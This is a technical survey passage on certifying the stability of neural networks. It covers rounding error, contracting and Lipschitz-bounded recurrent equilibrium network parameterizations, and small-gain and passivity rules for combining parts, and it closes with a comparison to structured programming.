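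A certificate must account for rounding in two places. The first is the verifier, which also computes with rounded numbers. Outward rounding handles this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the computed interval always contains the exact one. Preciado (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, follows this rule for certificates of contraction, treating the stored parameters as exact real numbers and accepting a certificate only if every inequality holds after rounding in the unfavourable direction.

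The second place is the deployed network, which outward rounding in the verifier does not automatically cover. In the example, a verifier that adds the two large numbers first gets the interval [1, 1], even with outward rounding, but a machine that adds from left to right outputs 0.

A box that allows only for rounded weights does not account for the error from rounding activations. Weights are rounded once, before the network runs, so the rounded network is one member of the box, but activations are rounded at every operation, and the error depends on the input and the order of addition. Tumlin and colleagues note this limit of ModelStar, whose intervals can represent 8-bit weights but not the fixed-point arithmetic that a quantized network may use.

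Bhattacharjee and colleagues give two ways to close this gap. The first applies when all weights, biases and inputs are multiples of suitable powers of two. If the absolute values of the terms in a neuron's sum add up to at most $2^{24}$ of the smallest units, every partial sum is exact, whatever the order of addition. The neuron above fails this test because the absolute values of its terms add up to $2^{25}+1$. The condition suits their networks, whose weights a language model wrote as small integers or short binary fractions, but trained weights rarely meet it.

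The second way is an error bound that also holds for any order of addition. For a neuron with n terms, counting the bias, the rounding error of the sum is at most

$$\frac{nu}{1-nu}\,\Big(\sum_j |w_jh_j| + |b|\Big), \qquad u = 2^{-24},$$

where the $h_j$ are the inputs that the machine actually computed. For 1,024 inputs, the factor in front is about 0.00006. If the absolute terms add up to 100, the error is at most 0.006, which a reasonable margin can absorb. If a chip also adds in a 16-bit format with $u = 2^{-11}$, the factor is about 1, and the bound is useless.

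A box of weights can cover this rounding error if the designer widens each neuron's bias interval by the error bound. For each input, the rounded calculation then gives the same output as an exact calculation with slightly different biases, which the certificate covers. These biases may differ between inputs, but the guarantee still applies because it holds for every combination of parameters and input. If neurons share a bias, each neuron needs its own error interval.

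The designer still has to know how the hardware adds numbers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list common settings that invalidate their results, including matrix units that reduce the precision of numbers before multiplying them and fast convolution algorithms that replace the original sums with different ones.

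## Parameterizing a network so that every weight setting is stable

Training with a projection or a penalty can break the stability condition, so a further step has to restore or check it. A direct parameterization avoids this by using a smooth map from a list of unconstrained numbers θ to the network's weights, where every θ gives a network that meets the condition. The formula w = 0.9 tanh(v) does the same for a single neuron. Ordinary gradient descent can then adjust θ without leaving the certified class.

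### Two small maps

A memory cell that keeps a fraction λ of its content at each step is stable when λ is between 0 and 1. The formula

$$\lambda = \exp(-\exp(\nu))$$

gives such a λ for every real number ν, about 0.37 at ν = 0 and 0.95 at ν = −3. After t steps the cell retains $\exp(-t\,e^{\nu})$ of its content, so it takes $e^{-\nu}$ steps to fall to 37 per cent. That is 1 step at ν = 0 and 20 steps at ν = −3.

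Every cell in this class forgets, but some forget arbitrarily slowly, so no single rate holds for the whole class. Setting λ = 0.99 exp(−exp(ν)) gives a common rate by keeping λ below 0.99. Without the factor of 0.99, 32-bit arithmetic also rounds λ to exactly 1 once ν drops below about −17.3, and the cell then never forgets.

For matrices, the Cayley transform plays a similar role. Take any square matrix J and form $S = J - J^\top$, which is skew-symmetric, meaning that $S^\top = -S$. Then

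$$Q = (I-S)(I+S)^{-1}$$

preserves the length of every vector. The reason is that $y^\top S y = 0$ for every y, so (I − S)y and (I + S)y are equally long. For example,

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{gives}\quad Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix},$$

a rotation by about 53 degrees that takes (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8). A recurrent network with the matrix 0.95Q and tanh units contracts at rate 0.95 or faster. The transform never produces a reflection, and it would need infinite entries in S to produce a half turn. Replacing S by $X^\top X + \varepsilon I + S$, with any X and a small positive ε, gives matrices with norm below 1 instead of exactly 1.

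### Recurrent equilibrium networks

Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, extend the idea to a large class of nonlinear networks. A recurrent equilibrium network (REN) has the form

$$\begin{aligned} x(t+1) &= Ax(t) + B_1w(t) + B_2u(t) + b_x \\ v(t) &= C_1x(t) + D_{11}w(t) + D_{12}u(t) + b_v, \qquad w(t) = \sigma(v(t)) \\ y(t) &= C_2x(t) + D_{21}w(t) + D_{22}u(t) + b_y. \end{aligned}$$

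Here x is the state, u is the input and y is the output, while v holds the neurons' inputs and w their outputs. The activation function σ has slopes between 0 and 1. The network is therefore a Lur'e system, meaning a linear system in a feedback loop with nonlinear components.

The matrix $D_{11}$ lets neurons take each other's outputs as inputs within a single time step. If it has nonzero entries only below the diagonal, as in ordinary deep networks, each neuron depends only on earlier ones, and the computer can evaluate them in order. With a full $D_{11}$, w appears on both sides of its own equation, which may have no solution or several. For example, a single ReLU neuron with w = ReLU(2w + b) has no solution at b = 1 and two solutions, 0 and 1, at b = −1.

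To prove contraction, let Δx, Δv and Δw be the differences between two trajectories under the same input. The slope limits give $\Delta w_i(\Delta v_i - \Delta w_i) \ge 0$ for each neuron. Adding these inequalities with positive weights, collected in a diagonal matrix Λ, gives

$$\Delta w^\top\Lambda(\Delta v - \Delta w) \ge 0.$$

It is then enough to find a positive definite P for which $V = \Delta x^\top P\,\Delta x$ satisfies

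$$V(t) - V(t+1) > 2\,\Delta w^\top\Lambda(\Delta v - \Delta w)$$

whenever Δx and Δw are not both zero. The right side is never negative, so V shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every step.

Written out in terms of the weights, this condition contains products of unknowns such as $A^\top PA$. Revay and colleagues remove the products by multiplying the state equation by an invertible matrix E and the neuron equation by Λ. With $F = EA$, $\tilde B_1 = EB_1$, $\tilde C_1 = \Lambda C_1$ and $\tilde D_{11} = \Lambda D_{11}$, the network is contracting if

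$$\begin{pmatrix} E+E^\top-\mathcal P & -\tilde C_1^\top & F^\top \\ -\tilde C_1 & 2\Lambda-\tilde D_{11}-\tilde D_{11}^\top & \tilde B_1^\top \\ F & \tilde B_1 & \mathcal P \end{pmatrix} \succ 0.$$

This is an LMI, since every block is linear in the unknowns. The Lyapunov matrix is $P = E^\top\mathcal P^{-1}E$. The middle block also guarantees that the neuron equation has exactly one solution.

### How the parameterization satisfies the inequality

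A solver could enforce the LMI during training, but this is slow. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks*, report that such constraints become a major bottleneck even for networks of up to about 100 neurons. They cite an earlier method that took almost 50 times as long as unconstrained training.

The direct parameterization works backwards. Instead of choosing weights and testing whether the large matrix is positive definite, it starts with a positive definite matrix and reads the weights off it:

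1. Choose any square matrix X and compute $H = X^\top X + \varepsilon I$, which is positive definite whatever X is. Divide H into blocks $H_{ij}$ of the same sizes as in the LMI.
2. Set $F = H_{31}$, $\tilde B_1 = H_{32}$, $\mathcal P = H_{33}$ and $\tilde C_1 = -H_{21}$.
3. Choose any square matrix Y and set $E = \tfrac12(H_{11} + \mathcal P + Y - Y^\top)$.
4. Let Λ be half the diagonal of $H_{22}$, and let $\tilde D_{11}$ be minus the part of $H_{22}$ below the diagonal.
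5. Undo the multiplications: $A = E^{-1}F$, $B_1 = E^{-1}\tilde B_1$, $C_1 = \Lambda^{-1}\tilde C_1$ and $D_{11} = \Lambda^{-1}\tilde D_{11}$.

The remaining weights and the biases do not affect contraction, so training can set them freely. Step 4 gives a $D_{11}$ that is zero on and above the diagonal, and a variant with a few more free parameters gives a full matrix.

With one state and one neuron, and ε small enough to ignore, take

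$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -2 & 2 \\ -2 & 2 & 1 \\ 2 & 1 & 6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Then E = 5 and Λ = 1, so A = 0.4, $B_1$ = 0.2 and $C_1$ = 2. Without input or biases, the network is x(t+1) = 0.4x(t) + 0.2σ(2x(t)). The slope of this update lies between 0.4 and 0.8, so the network is contracting. Suppose a large training step changes the upper-right entry of X from 1 to 10. The weights become A ≈ 0.37 and $B_1$ ≈ −0.15. The slope then lies between 0.07 and 0.37, so the network is still contracting.

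The construction covers every network that the LMI can certify. The small ε excludes none of them, because multiplying H by a constant leaves the weights unchanged. The class includes all stable linear systems, all deep feedforward networks, and the previously known sets of contracting recurrent networks, including Miller and Hardt's. These networks have no common contraction rate, but a variant of the LMI fixes one in advance.

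Step 2 is possible because F, $\tilde B_1$, $\tilde C_1$ and $\mathcal P$ each have their own block. For LMIs without this layout, Tang, Goertzen and Azizan (2026), in *LMI-Net*, attach a layer that projects a network's output onto the set of solutions. They prove that the projection converges to a solution, but it is iterative, so a program that stops it early should still check the inequality.

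### Adding a Lipschitz bound

Every contracting REN has some finite Lipschitz constant from input signals to output signals, but it may be very large. To prescribe a bound γ, one compares two trajectories with different inputs and requires

$$V(t+1) - V(t) \le \gamma\lVert\Delta u(t)\rVert^2 - \tfrac1\gamma\lVert\Delta y(t)\rVert^2.$$

Summing over time, for equal starting states, gives $\sum_t\lVert\Delta y\rVert^2 \le \gamma^2\sum_t\lVert\Delta u\rVert^2$.

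The parameterization needs two changes. First, the matrix $D_{22}$, which maps the input directly to the output, must have norm below γ, and setting it to γ times a Cayley transform of the second kind above ensures this. Second, the construction adds terms to H that grow with the free input and output weights. For a network with one state and $D_{22} = 0$, a free input weight b adds b²/γ to $\mathcal P$ and half as much to E. The weight the network uses, b/E, is therefore at most 2γ/b, so increasing b eventually makes the network less sensitive.

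Revay and colleagues measured how much the bound reduces accuracy on vibration data from an F-16 fighter with a shaker mounted on its wing. Each network had about 118,000 parameters and predicted the readings of three accelerometers. To see how tight the bounds were, they also searched for the pair of inputs that changed the output most. The table shows the results for networks with a triangular $D_{11}$.

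| Guaranteed bound γ | Largest ratio found | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% |
| 60 | 44.9 | 18.5% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% |
| contraction only | 91.0 | 16.2% |

The true Lipschitz constant lies between the values in the first two columns, so the strictest bound is at most 14 per cent too high. The gap is wider at γ = 100, either because the bound is loose or because the search missed the worst inputs. Lowering the bound to 10 nearly doubles the error.

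Requiring only contraction did not measurably reduce accuracy here, since the REN predicted slightly better than an LSTM of the same size. An older contracting class, equivalent to a REN with $D_{11} = 0$, had an error of 24 per cent. On this task, the richness of the class affected accuracy more than the stability constraint did. But a vibrating airframe is a damped system, which favours stable models.

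### R2DN

The neurons of a REN with triangular $D_{11}$ have to wait for one another, which wastes a graphics processor built for parallel work. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2025), in *R2DN*, set $D_{11}$ to zero and replace σ with a whole feedforward network φ whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The proof is a small-gain argument. If φ never enlarges a difference, and the linear part shrinks every difference on its way from w back to v, differences die out around the loop. The matrix H becomes

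$$H = X^\top X + \varepsilon I + \begin{pmatrix} C_1^\top C_1 & 0 \\ 0 & \tilde B_1\tilde B_1^\top \end{pmatrix},$$

and the designer reads A and $B_1$ off it much as before.

The small-gain condition does not use the fact that σ never decreases, so it can reject an update that the slope condition accepts, but rewriting the update with a different activation can make it pass. For example, x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) − 1.5 tanh(x(t)) is contracting because its slope lies between −0.6 and 0.9. It fails the small-gain test because the absolute values of its coefficients sum to 2.4, and the test requires a sum below 1. The same update equals 0.15x + 0.75φ(x), where φ(x) = x − 2 tanh(x) has a slope between −1 and 1. These coefficients sum to 0.9, so the update passes. Training adjusts φ together with the linear part, so it can find such a form by itself.

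In five tasks on a GPU, R2DN ran 14.5 to 45.7 times faster than a REN with a similar number of parameters. One step of the F-16 model took 12.6 microseconds with R2DN and 283 with the REN. R2DN's accuracy was similar on most tasks, slightly worse on the F-16 data and on classifying small colour photographs pixel by pixel, and better on a state-estimation task. CPUs run triangular RENs more efficiently than GPUs do, so R2DN's speed advantage may be smaller on a CPU. Barbara and colleagues tested only contracting networks. Their version with a prescribed Lipschitz bound sets $D_{22}$ to zero, which may limit what it can represent when the bound is tight.

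### Networks with a stable inverse

Some applications need to recover the input from the output, such as finding the force that caused a measured movement. But a stable network may have an unstable inverse. *Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN* (Zhang, Wang and Manchester, 2025) uses the REN parameterization to guarantee that the network and its inverse are both contracting. The designer chooses two numbers μ and ν, and the distance between any two outputs is then always between μ and ν times the distance between their inputs.

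They tested a model with μ = 0.1 and ν = 5 on four simulated carts joined by nonlinear springs. The model's inverse recovered the force on the first cart from noisy measurements of the last cart's position. Inversion can amplify output noise at most tenfold. The model fitted the data somewhat less well than a REN constrained only to be contracting, as expected, because it belongs to a smaller class of models.

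This model has orthogonal matrices between its layers, which are built with the Cayley transform and lose no information. It also uses orthogonal layers with a state, which can represent a pure time delay. The stable inverse of a layer with a state runs backwards in time, so it works on recordings but not on live data.

### Layers for feedforward networks

A network with orthogonal weight matrices and activations with slopes between 0 and 1 has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 at any depth. For 20 layers of norm 1.5, multiplying the layer norms gives a bound of about 3,300.

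The static version of a REN drops the state and keeps only the neuron equation, z = σ(Wz + Ux + b), with output weights $W_o$. In their 2020 work, Revay and colleagues set

$$W = I - \Psi(V^\top V + \varepsilon I + S),$$

where Ψ is a positive diagonal matrix, V is any square matrix and S is skew-symmetric. For one neuron this allows any W below 1, which is exactly the range in which a ReLU neuron always has one solution. A Lipschitz bound γ adds two terms inside the bracket, built from U and $W_o$ and divided by 2γ. In small image-classification experiments, the resulting bounds were close to the largest sensitivity that an attack could find.

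Similar layers can have other properties built in. Khodagholi, Karimi and Yousefi (2026), in *Certified Comparative Statics for Conservation-Law Equilibrium Layers*, trained a layer that divides a limited resource among competitors. Throughout training, increasing one competitor's abundance never leaves more of the resource free.

Differential equations are another source of certified layers. Solutions of

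$$\dot x = -A^\top\sigma(Ax+b)$$

never move apart, because the right side is the downhill direction of a convex function. Following the equation for a short time h gives the layer $x - hA^\top\sigma(Ax+b)$. The step can spoil the property, however. If x and A are single numbers with A² = 10, and h = 0.3, the layer doubles differences wherever σ has slope 1. The eigenvalues of the layer's derivative lie between 1 − h‖A‖² and 1, so the Lipschitz constant is at most 1 whenever h ≤ 2/‖A‖². Computing h from A turns this into a direct parameterization. Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, derive their Convex Potential Layer from flows of this kind. The derivative is always a symmetric matrix, so no single layer can represent a quarter turn.

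Ehrhardt and colleagues also describe networks that approximate a physical system known to be Lyapunov stable and have that stability built in.

### Estimating a hidden state

An observer is a program that estimates a system's full state from a few measurements. In a contracting observer, all trajectories converge to one another. So if the system's true trajectory is one of them, the estimate converges to the true state from any starting guess.

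Revay and colleagues trained a REN observer on 100,000 simulated steps of a chemical reaction spreading along a line. The simulation had 51 points, and the observer received only the value at the middle point and the known conditions at the ends. Starting from a wrong guess, its estimate quickly approached the true state. A second copy of the simulation, started from the same wrong guess, did not converge to the first.

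The parameterization guarantees that the observer's trajectories converge to one another, but only training can make the true state's trajectory one of them. If the observer's one-step prediction is off by at most ρ, its estimate can be off by up to 2ρ/(1 − α) in the long run, or by more if P weights some directions more heavily than others. At a contraction rate of α = 0.95, one-step errors of 0.01 can add up to a long-run error of 0.4.

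### Flying a quadrotor

In *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees*, Pries and Ryll (2025) added a REN with 32 states and 256 neurons to a conventional quadrotor controller. At each step, the controller predicts the next state from a model of the aircraft, and the REN receives the difference between the observed and predicted states. If the model is exact, this difference comes only from outside disturbances. The REN's output then cannot affect its input, so adding the REN creates no new feedback loop. The combined system is therefore stable if the REN is contracting and the flight loop is stable.

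They compared it with model predictive control, which solves an optimization problem at every step, and with the same controller without the REN. Each entry gives the position error over 30 simulated flights, excluding crashes, and the share of flights that crashed.

| Disturbance | Without REN | Predictive control | With REN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 N outside force | 0.65 m, 7% | 0.71 m, 27% | 0.34 m, 3% |
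| 30% more mass | 0.89 m, 7% | 0.78 m, 10% | 0.62 m, 0% |
| 30% slower motors | 0.49 m, 0% | 0.42 m, 0% | 0.44 m, 0% |

The force is about twice the weight of the 0.72 kg aircraft, and training had included forces of up to 20 N. The REN version took 0.576 milliseconds per command, compared with about 3 milliseconds for predictive control. Predictive control was more accurate on two of the three paths that demanded more thrust than the motors could produce. The REN version had the smallest error on a real quadrotor in strong artificial wind.

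Pries and Ryll claim "universal stability guarantees", but their proof assumes an exact model and a base controller that already makes the flight loop contracting. With the wrong mass, the difference signal depends on the control, which creates a feedback loop through the REN, and they note that stability then also requires a Lipschitz bound on the REN. The proof therefore doesn't cover the results for changed mass and motors, which are measurements. The one crash under the 15 N force also shows that the assumptions can fail in practice. The simulated aircraft had air drag that the controller's model left out, and the motors have limits.

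### Global and regional constraints

Under a constant input, all trajectories of a contracting network converge to a single resting state. The class therefore excludes anything that stores a bit indefinitely, like the bistable cell, and anything that keeps oscillating by itself. In principle it excludes little else, because RENs include networks that apply a nonlinear function to a finite window of recent inputs. Miller and Hardt showed that such networks can imitate any contracting model, though they may need a much larger state.

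Many real systems are stable only near their normal operating point, and a global constraint fits them badly. Consider

$$x(t+1) = 0.8\,x(t) + 0.5\,\mathrm{dz}(x(t)) + u(t),$$

where the deadzone function dz is 0 between −1 and 1 and rises with slope 1 outside that interval. Without input, the state goes to zero from any start below about 1.67 in size and grows without limit from any start above it. Two trajectories at 1.2 and 1.5 move from 0.3 to 0.39 apart in one step, so no model that shrinks every distance at every step can reproduce even the data from the stable region.

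A regional test is less strict than a global one. For states up to 1.6 in size, dz(x)/x is at most 0.375, so the state's multiplier is at most 0.8 + 0.5·0.375 ≈ 0.99. A global test has to allow for a ratio of 1, which gives a multiplier of 1.3, so the system fails. However, the regional guarantee holds only for small enough inputs. The state is sure to stay within 1.6 only if no input exceeds 0.02. For the smaller region up to 1.2, the limit rises to 0.14.

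University of Stuttgart's *Guaranteeing Stability and Generalization in Neural Network Models for Dynamical Systems* (2026) announces a method by Frank, Shakib and Staab for training recurrent networks with deadzone activations under LMI constraints. These constraints certify that states starting in a given region never leave it. Training has to enforce them, rather than using a map from free parameters to weights that satisfy them. The announcement reports that the method identified systems that global methods could not, but gives no figures.

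### What "certified for any training run" covers

The stability guarantee covers the whole class of networks, so it does not depend on the data, the loss function, the step size or when training stops. A REN trained on mislabelled data can be useless, but it will still be stable. Randomly chosen parameters also give a contracting network, which suits echo state networks. Revay and colleagues drew a REN with 50 states and 500 neurons at random, trained only its output weights, and used it in a controller whose stability was guaranteed in advance.

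However, the guarantee covers only weights that the map computes from the free numbers θ, and editing those weights afterward can break it. For example, the stable matrices A and B from Manchester and colleagues are both in the REN class, but their unstable average is not. Averaging the θ of two trained RENs and recomputing the weights does keep the result in the class. When compressing a network, rounding θ also keeps it in the class as long as the computer then calculates the weights accurately, but rounding the finished weights may not.

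The guarantee also holds only if the weights stay fixed during a run. Each θ has its own Lyapunov matrix P, and after a switch from one θ to another, the distance between trajectories can be larger under the new P than under the old one. This is why alternating A and B makes the state grow, although both are in the class. Training a REN while it operates can therefore destabilize it, even if every set of weights it uses has a valid certificate.

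## Assembling certified parts, and the comparison with structured programming

A practical system often combines networks of different kinds. A designer may feed a contracting network into an ordinary feedforward one, or connect two networks in a loop. Each part can have its own certificate, and a few rules determine what those certificates prove about the whole.

### Series and parallel connections

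When one function feeds another, their Lipschitz constants multiply, because the second function can stretch the differences the first produces. When a network adds the outputs of two functions, the constants add.

Residual networks use both rules. Each block adds a correction to its input, giving x + 0.1f(x). If f is 1-Lipschitz (its Lipschitz constant is at most 1), the block's constant is at most 1.1, and the bound for 24 blocks in series is $1.1^{24}$, or about 9.85. Blocks of the form 0.9x + 0.1f(x) have a bound of 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, as does any series of them, but the direct path through 24 such blocks carries only $0.9^{24}$, or about 8 per cent, of the input.

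Nobody can prove a better bound than 9.85 from the constants alone, because the function f might return its input, and every block would then multiply differences by 1.1. If f instead returned −x, the same 24 blocks would shrink every difference to 8 per cent of its size.

Composed bounds become very loose when layers stretch different directions. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has norm 2, so the bound for the pair is 4, although the pair returns every vector unchanged. For ten such pairs, the bound exceeds a million, but the true constant is still 1. A single LMI for the whole network can take the directions into account, but changing any layer means solving it again.

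### The small-gain theorem

In a feedback loop a signal passes through the same parts again and again. Suppose the first part receives an outside signal u plus the output of the second part, and the second part receives the output of the first. Call the first part's total input e. If the parts have gains $g_1$ and $g_2$, then

$$\lVert e\rVert \le \lVert u\rVert + g_1g_2\lVert e\rVert, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lVert e\rVert \le \frac{\lVert u\rVert}{1-g_1g_2} \quad\text{if } g_1g_2 < 1.$$

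This is the small-gain theorem. Gains of 0.8 and 1.1 have a product of 0.88, so the loop is stable even though the second part amplifies on its own. The total input is at most 1/(1 − 0.88), or about 8.3, times the outside signal. This factor is the sum 1 + 0.88 + 0.88² + ⋯, with one term for each trip round the loop. It rises steeply as the product approaches 1. If the second gain were 1.2, the factor would be 25, and at 1.25 there would be no bound.

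A network with biases can produce a nonzero output when its input is zero, so the ratio of output to input has no finite bound. In that case, the engineer applies the theorem to the difference between two runs, where the biases cancel.

### Passivity

The small-gain test ignores signs, so it treats a loop that opposes disturbances the same as one that reinforces them. Passivity takes the sign into account. A system is passive if it can never give out more energy than it has received and stored. In continuous time, this means it has a stored energy V ≥ 0 with $\dot V \le u^\top y$, where u is the input and y the output.

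Take a neuron with $\dot x = -x + u$ and output y = tanh x. With V = ln cosh x, whose derivative is tanh x,

$$\dot V = uy - x\tanh x \le uy,$$

so the neuron is passive and also loses energy whenever x is not zero. Now connect two of them with opposite signs, $u_1 = -k_1y_2$ and $u_2 = k_2y_1$, where both strengths are positive. In the weighted sum $k_2V_1 + k_1V_2$ the exchange terms $-k_1k_2y_1y_2$ and $+k_1k_2y_1y_2$ cancel, and only the losses remain. Both neurons therefore come to rest for every pair of positive strengths, whereas the small-gain theorem certifies them only if $k_1k_2 < 1$.

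The same cancellation works for any two passive systems in a loop with a minus sign. Passive systems in parallel also form a passive system, because their stored energies add. Passive systems in series may not. An integrator, $\dot x = u$ with output $x$, is passive, but two in series are not. If the pair starts at rest and its input is +1 for one unit of time and −1 for the next, it receives 1/6 of a unit of energy in the first interval and gives out 5/6 in the second.

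Passivity can also easily be lost when a computer replaces continuous time with discrete steps, which the continuous-time proof does not cover. If $k_1 = k_2 = 10$ and a program advances the two neurons in steps of 0.1, small deviations grow by about 35 per cent per step. For them to shrink, the step would have to be shorter than about 0.02.

### Contracting parts and vector Lyapunov functions

As with stacked LSTM and GRU layers, a chain of contracting networks without feedback is contracting, however strong the connections are. A strong connection only makes the temporary growth larger, as in the earlier matrix with 0.9 on its diagonal and 5 in the corner. Feedback requires a further condition. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the distances between two trajectories in each part, and suppose that

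$$\begin{aligned} d_1(t+1) &\le \alpha_1d_1(t) + k_{12}d_2(t) \\ d_2(t+1) &\le k_{21}d_1(t) + \alpha_2d_2(t). \end{aligned}$$

If both contraction rates are below 1, the two distances go to zero when $k_{12}k_{21} < (1-\alpha_1)(1-\alpha_2)$. For example, when both rates are 0.9 and $k_{12} = 5$, the condition requires the return connection $k_{21}$ to be below 0.002. Dividing the inequality by its right side gives the small-gain condition again, since the gain of the first part from $d_2$ to $d_1$ is at most $k_{12}/(1-\alpha_1)$.

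The pair $(d_1, d_2)$ is a vector Lyapunov function, which has one positive function per part instead of a single one for the whole system. The engineer studies each part alone, bounds its influence on the others, and checks a matrix with one row per part, no matter how many states each part has. Because the method treats every influence as harmful, it would fail to certify the passive pair of neurons at high strengths.

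As early as 1988, Michel, Farrell and Porod, in *Stability Results for Neural Networks*, applied this approach to Hopfield networks, treating each neuron as a separate system. A Hopfield network is a recurrent network that obeys

$$\dot x_i = -b_ix_i + \sum_j A_{ij}G_j(x_j) + U_i(t).$$

The leak $b_i$ pulls neuron i towards zero, $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, $G_j$ is an S-shaped curve, and $U_i$ is an outside input. Many papers of the time assumed that $A_{ij} = A_{ji}$. Michel and colleagues did not need this assumption, because they used a weighted sum of Lyapunov functions, one per neuron.

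Two neurons with leak 1, G = tanh, $A_{12} = 2$ and $A_{21} = 0.4$ show how it works. Without outside inputs or self-connections, the function $V = |x_1| + 2.2|x_2|$ satisfies

$$\dot V \le -|x_1| + 2|x_2| + 2.2\,(0.4|x_1| - |x_2|) = -0.12|x_1| - 0.2|x_2|.$$

This calculation uses only the absolute values of the strengths, so it covers every $A_{12}$ between −2 and 2 and every $A_{21}$ between −0.4 and 0.4, even if the strengths change during a run. Michel and colleagues give a single condition of this kind for any number of neurons. It covers every network in which each connection has some fraction, from 0 to 1, of its full strength. They suggest using it as a constraint on learning.

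They also bound the effect of outside inputs. In the example, if the inputs raise $\dot V$ by at most κ, V settles to at most 11κ.

Their conditions apply near one chosen resting state, which suits networks that store memories as several resting states. For example, the neuron $\dot x = -x + 2\tanh x$ has an unstable resting state at 0 and stable ones at about ±1.915, much like the earlier discrete-time neuron with weight 1.2. A local condition can certify each stable state and a region of attraction around it, but the neuron fails a global contraction test.

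### Sensitivity to the weights

Bounds on the effect of weight changes combine in a similar way. In 2024 Large and co-authors introduced the modular norm, which measures a change to all the weights of a network by its largest possible effect on the output. Take three layers in series, and measure each layer's weight change $\Delta w_i$ so that a change of size 1 alters that layer's own output by at most 1. If the second and third layers have Lipschitz constants 3 and 2, small changes alter the final output by at most about

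$$6\lVert\Delta w_1\rVert + 2\lVert\Delta w_2\rVert + \lVert\Delta w_3\rVert.$$

The designer gives each layer a share of the permitted change in the output. If the output may move by 0.06 and the shares are equal, each term may reach 0.02. The third layer's weights can then change by 0.02, the second's by 0.01 and the first's by about 0.003. The three layers together form a module with its own Lipschitz constant and norm, so the designer can use it as a part of a larger network and repeat the calculation.

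Large and co-authors designed the norm for training, so that a step size tuned on a small network also works on a larger one. Bernstein and Newhouse later used it to choose the direction of each training step. The formula above is incomplete as a certificate for a box of weights, because it omits the products of changes in different layers. It also doesn't cover networks with a state unless they are unrolled for a fixed number of steps.

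### How structured programming restricts programs

Software engineers faced a comparable choice in the 1960s between programs of any form and programs built from a few constructs with known proof rules. Early programs relied on "go to" statements, which could send the computer from any line to almost any other, and programmers often drew a flowchart and copied it into code. Structured programming replaced these jumps with what Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, called "a few, well-chosen sequencing constructs". egdaylight, who writes on Dijkstra's work, gives three examples: doing one thing after another, choosing between two alternatives, and repeating something while a condition holds.

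Dijkstra had explained his objection to jumps in a 1968 letter, which the journal's editors titled "Go to statement considered harmful". Leroy (2024) reproduces its first page in *The birth of control structures*. Dijkstra argued that a reader has to know how far a program has got to understand the value of a variable. His example is a variable n that counts the people entering a room. Between someone's arrival and the next update, n is one too low. In a structured program, the reader can identify the computer's position from a line of the text, a count for each enclosing loop and, if the program has procedures, the active calls. With unrestricted jumps, the only general measure of progress may be the number of actions since the start, which doesn't help the reader.

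The proof rules came from Hoare in 1969. His rule for a loop requires an invariant, a condition that every pass through the loop preserves. For example, a loop can compute n! by starting with r = 1 and m = n and, while m > 0, multiplying r by m and then lowering m by 1. The invariant is r·m! = n!. It holds at the start, and each pass moves one factor from m! to r. At the end m is 0, so r = n!. A separate argument shows that the loop stops: m is a whole number that falls on every pass and never drops below zero.

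Programmers were slow to adopt such proofs. According to *Correct by construction* (2018), they found Hoare's method difficult to use in practice. In *Structured programming*, Dijkstra therefore asked "for what program structures can we give correctness proofs without undue labour", even for large programs, rather than how to prove a given program correct. He believed that programs with these structures would meet every programming need.

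### The theorem that nothing is lost

In 1966, Böhm and Jacopini gave structured programming mathematical support by proving that sequences, choices and loops can reproduce any flowchart, as long as the program may use extra true-or-false values to keep track of its position.

Leroy gives a simple proof of a related theorem, which needs just one loop:

1. Cut the program into blocks that run straight through and end in a jump, and number them from 1.
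2. Replace each jump to block k by the assignment pc := k, where pc is a new variable. A jump to the end sets pc to 0.
3. Put all the blocks inside one large choice that runs the block whose number is pc.
4. Repeat this choice until pc is 0.

This version appeared in a 1967 letter by Cooper, though many textbooks credit it to Böhm and Jacopini. Harel traced the idea back to work by Kleene in 1936.

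The result satisfies the rules of structured programming but is no easier to understand than the original, because pc now controls the order of execution as the jumps did. The theorem guarantees that a structured version exists, but the programmer must still find one with a useful invariant. In 1974, Kosaraju studied a stricter kind of equivalence that allows neither extra variables nor copied code.

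Knuth defended some jumps in the same year. One of his examples, in Leroy's version, stores a value under a key in a table. The search ends either at the key or at an empty slot, and the program must do something different in each case. Two jumps express this directly, while a plain loop has to test again afterwards which case ended the search. A statement that exits the loop early, which many languages now have, avoids the second test but repeats one short instruction. According to Wordyard (2006), Knuth thought his colleagues paid too much attention to removing jumps and too little to good structure. He still wanted proofs, and Knuth (1974) includes a section on the "axiomatics of jumps", so for him a jump could be acceptable if it came with a proof rule.

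Organizations that adopted the method reported good results. *The management of software engineering* (Mills, 1980) describes an IBM division that based its main standards on theorems about program structure. One of its projects, for a navy helicopter and ship, took over 200 person-years, and all 45 deliveries were on time and under budget. *Standardized Development of Computer Software* (Tausworthe, 1976) cites industry data in which such standards generally improved productivity by more than 50 per cent. Neither result isolates the effect of restricting the constructs, because the same standards also covered design, documentation and testing.

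### How far the comparison holds

Most elements of structured programming have a counterpart in the design of stable networks.

| Structured programs | Stable networks |
|---|---|
| one statement after another | parts in series |
| a choice between two alternatives | switching between two networks |
| a loop | a recurrent network or a feedback loop |
| an invariant | a region that the state never leaves |
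| a quantity that falls at every pass | a Lyapunov function |
| a procedure's specification | a stated input range and gain |
| the theorem that nothing computable is lost | no counterpart for stable networks in general |

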